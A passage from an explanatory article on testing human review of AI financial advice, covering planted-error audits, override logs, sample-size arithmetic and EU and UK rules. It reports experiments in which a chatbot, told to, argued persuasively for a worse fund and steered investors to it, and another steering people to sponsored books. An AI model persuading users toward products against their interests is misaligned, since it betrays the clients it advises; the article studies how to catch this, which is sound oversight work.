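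Most recommendations have no such clear answer. For these, several experienced advisers could judge a sample of cases independently, without seeing the AI's output. If they all choose portfolios between 3 and 5 on a seven-step scale, the firm can count a recommendation of 1 or 7 as wrong and leave the rest unscored. The advisers may share a mistaken habit, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the AI erred than its recommending a dominated option would be.

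Client satisfaction is a poor measure of advice quality, because investors rated the chatbot only slightly lower when it promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit, but they don't treat it as proof of bad advice.

### First judgments and the choice of cases

Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's advice does not reliably stop people from deferring to it, but it lets the firm see what went wrong. If an adviser who approves a bad portfolio had first chosen a better one, the firm should change how it presents the AI's advice. If the adviser was wrong from the start, more training might help. Because recording first judgments takes time, the firm could require them in a random fifth of cases.

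A firm that reviews every recommendation may not review any of them properly. With 500 hours of reviewers' time and 10,000 recommendations a year, reviewers have three minutes for each. If the firm selects 2,000 for review, they have 15 minutes for each. The best candidates for review are recommendations that could do serious harm, would be hard to reverse, depend on information the client may have and the AI lacks, or direct money into the firm's own products. Trades that restore a target allocation the client has already approved can usually go ahead without individual review.

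The firm should also check a random sample of the cases it would otherwise skip. If reviewers thoroughly examine 300 of these and find no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate among all such cases is below about 1%.

### Planting known errors

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who handles 200 cases will see about ten errors, which is too few to judge the reviewer by. If the reviewer catches six, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. The firm would also need someone to recheck all 200 cases to find out which ten were wrong.

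Planted errors address both problems. If the firm adds 40 faulty recommendations, the reviewer faces about 50 errors in 240 cases. A reviewer who catches 30 of them has the same 60% catch rate, but the larger number of errors narrows the plausible range to between 46% and 72%. Many airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags.

A planted error should come with the kind of argument the AI would make for it, because people accept wrong answers more often when a chatbot defends them. The firm can instruct its own model to argue for the faulty recommendation, as Greubel and colleagues did with the worse fund. It should also plant some correct but unusual recommendations, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by rejecting anything that looks odd.

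At 15 minutes a case, 40 planted errors take each reviewer ten hours, a sixth of the total. Someone also has to write the errors and confirm that they are wrong. The errors must never reach a real client, so the firm should use fictional clients or old cases and block any resulting trades. Reviewers may resent secret tests, so the firm should tell them that it runs tests and how it will use the results.

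Tests with planted errors can still mismeasure how well a reviewer catches the AI's real errors. A reviewer might catch 90% of invented fund names but only 30% of overly cautious portfolios. If the firm plants mostly invented names and its AI mostly errs by making portfolios too cautious, the test will greatly overstate how well clients are protected. Reviewers may also be more alert than usual when a fifth of their cases contain errors. Spreading the 40 planted errors over 2,000 real cases would lower that share to about 7%, but the test would take much longer.

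### Feedback and the override log

Reviewers should learn the result of each planted case within a day or so, while they still remember their reasoning. The firm should tell them which errors it planted. Otherwise, reviewers may conclude that the AI is wrong a fifth of the time and start rejecting good advice. On real cases, feedback should cover what the firm can check immediately, such as fees, and leave out last month's returns.

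For every override, the log should record the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's final decision, the reason and, where available, the first judgment. The firm then scores the decision against the benchmark. One reviewer's results might look like this:

| | Reviewer approved | Reviewer overrode |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (190 cases) | 180 | 10 |
| AI wrong, real error (10 cases) | 4 | 6 |
| AI wrong, planted error (40 cases) | 16 | 24 |

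The reviewer made 30 justified overrides and ten mistaken ones, but 24 of the justified ones corrected errors that the firm had planted. On the 200 real cases, the reviewer fixed six errors and introduced ten, assuming that each override of a right recommendation made it wrong. Under that assumption, the review increased the number of wrong recommendations to clients from ten to 14. The firm should therefore use planted cases to estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, and real cases to judge whether the review improves the advice.

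### Deciding when the arrangement has failed

The firm should set its limit on missed AI errors before the test, because it will be tempted to loosen the limit if the results are disappointing. Suppose it decides that missed errors should affect no more than 2% of the recommendations that reach clients. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers can accept at most 40% of its wrong advice.

The reviewer in the table accepted 20 of 50 errors, or 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 54%. If the firm wants good evidence that the rate is below 40%, it should require the reviewer to accept no more than 13 of the 50. A reviewer whose true rate was 40% would do that well by luck less than 5% of the time.

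A second limit should apply to how often reviewers reject correct advice, since they could otherwise pass the test by rejecting everything. The firm also needs to decide what to do if reviewers fail. It might stop the AI from making that type of recommendation, or add an automatic check for the errors reviewers miss.

### How many people a test needs

To find out whether a new safeguard works, the firm can assign it to a random half of the participants. In the fund experiment, about 66% of investors chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it. Suppose the firm hopes that a safeguard will reduce this to 55%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a drop (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the safeguard does nothing. These requirements correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula:

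*People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.66 − 0.55)² ≈ 306*

Greubel and colleagues' experiment was large, with about 300 investors in each of these groups, but it could only just detect an 11-point drop in the share choosing the worse fund. Detecting a drop half that size would take about 1,200 people per group. Yet an 11-point drop is modest, because the chatbot's bad advice had raised that share by 29 points.

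The firm would need more people to show that the safeguard doesn't make investors less likely to follow good advice. About 87% of investors chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it. If the safeguard has no effect on this figure, the firm would need about 710 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of 5 percentage points or more.

Few firms have that many advisers, but each adviser can judge many cases. These judgments are not independent, because a trusting adviser will tend to accept one error after another. If each adviser sees 20 planted errors and the correlation between one adviser's judgments is 0.2, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of 4.8:

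*306 × (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 1,469 judgments, or 74 advisers per group*

Treating the judgments as independent would suggest that 16 advisers were enough. A firm with only ten advisers could pool its results with other firms, or have each adviser work one period with the safeguard and one without. Comparing each adviser's results across the two periods keeps differences between advisers from affecting the comparison, though habits from the first period may carry over into the second.

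### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

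artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not investment advice. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance, software that judges whether a product suits a customer falls outside the credit-scoring category unless it also helps assess creditworthiness. A bank could therefore owe the duties for high-risk systems on its credit-scoring AI but not on its investment-advice AI.

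*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

Even where Article 14 applies, it does not set a maximum rate at which overseers can accept wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of automation bias, including the context in which people use a system. Awareness alone also seems a weak remedy, since many young investors in the FCA's survey knew that AI makes mistakes but would still act on its advice alone. A provider that could show how often overseers caught planted errors would have much better evidence of effective oversight than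 one that had only trained its users.

European financial law covers investment advice more directly. Greubel and colleagues say that a chatbot that uses a client's circumstances to recommend a particular fund would generally be giving investment advice under MiFID II, the EU's investment rules. The firm must then act in the client's best interests and check that the fund is suitable, as it would with a human adviser. MiFID II also bans staff incentives to recommend one product when another would serve the client better. The researchers want regulators to clarify that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product.

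General-purpose chatbots do not fit easily within these rules. Katanich reported in *Personal finance and AI* that, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority, no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give investment advice. The authority also wants firms that use AI in advice to prioritise human oversight.

The UK has chosen not to write special rules for AI. In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply its existing rules. A law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) advised companies to expect closer scrutiny and be ready to prove that they meet the regulator's expectations. An override log would be one way to provide that proof.

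In November the FCA addressed AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as advise. Legal obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Albu reported in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the regulator is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation.

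### What carries over from finance

Persuasive AI advice is a danger outside finance too. A chatbot steered people towards sponsored books, and an AI that has written a research plan or software can argue for it just as fluently. Feedback can also be lacking in these settings. Someone who approves an AI's software may not learn about a flaw for months. This matters because, in the quiz experiments, people without feedback relied on a bad assistant about as much as on a good one.

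Oversight tasks often lack the known best answer that a fund-choice experiment can use. A dominated fund is wrong for every investor who puts in the same amount, but two experts may disagree about whether a research plan is sound. Without a benchmark, nobody can calculate how often reviewers accept wrong advice. Testers can still plant errors in the parts of the work that have right answers, such as a calculation or a security check, or use old projects whose outcomes they know. But a reviewer could catch every faulty calculation and still approve a plan with a harmful aim. A highly capable AI might also make mistakes that testers would never think to plant.

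Overseers of such systems may also not see many similar cases. An adviser reviews hundreds of portfolios, so the firm can build up a record and tolerate occasional mistakes. A reviewer's record on routine tasks is a much weaker guide to how they would handle an unusual decision. A good average is also little reassurance if one error could be disastrous. A reviewer with a 95% chance of catching each dangerous error, independently of the others, still has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten.

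The financial experiments are therefore better evidence that human oversight can fail than of how often it will fail elsewhere. Many participants were ordinary people choosing for themselves with small sums at stake. Trained overseers may be more careful, but training does not guarantee this, since some professionals followed biased AI as often as fair AI.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

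As an AI improves, its reviewers need to be more selective. If all mistakes cost the same, a review helps only when reviewers override less than this share of the AI's right advice:

*Limit = share of errors caught × AI's error rate ÷ (1 − AI's error rate)*

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 60% of its errors can override up to 3.2% of its correct recommendations without making the advice worse overall. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is 0.6%, or about one correct recommendation in 165. The presence of a reviewer who exceeds this limit may still reassure clients.

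This is a strong argument for giving reviewers less say over individual cases. The economist Johannes Walter warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes Green's proposal to make institutions responsible instead. An organisation would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval.

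The FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, anticipates a similar shift in people's roles. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a spectrum from people doing tasks themselves to people setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing what AI agents produce.

One argument for keeping human discretion is that some mistakes do more harm than others. If missing an AI error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the limit for the AI with a 1% error rate rises from 0.6% to 6%. Reviewers may also have information that the AI lacks, as the Chinese loan officers did after their interviews. And a fault in one model can affect every client at once, while reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

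Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whose interests an AI will serve. The model in the fund experiment could nearly always identify the better fund, yet it promoted the worse one when the researchers told it to. A firm that removed its reviewers because its AI was accurate would have nobody to notice such a change in instructions. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 14 also requires that people be able to override the output.

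A firm can give reviewers more freedom in some kinds of cases than in others. Where logged overrides have done more good than harm, allowing for how serious each kind of mistake is, reviewers should keep their discretion. Elsewhere, the firm could require them to name a fact the AI didn't have, or get a second reviewer's agreement, before changing a recommendation. They should always be able to pause the system if they suspect a wider fault. The firm should also keep testing them with planted errors in areas where it no longer reviews every case, because they might otherwise lose the skill to take over when the AI fails.
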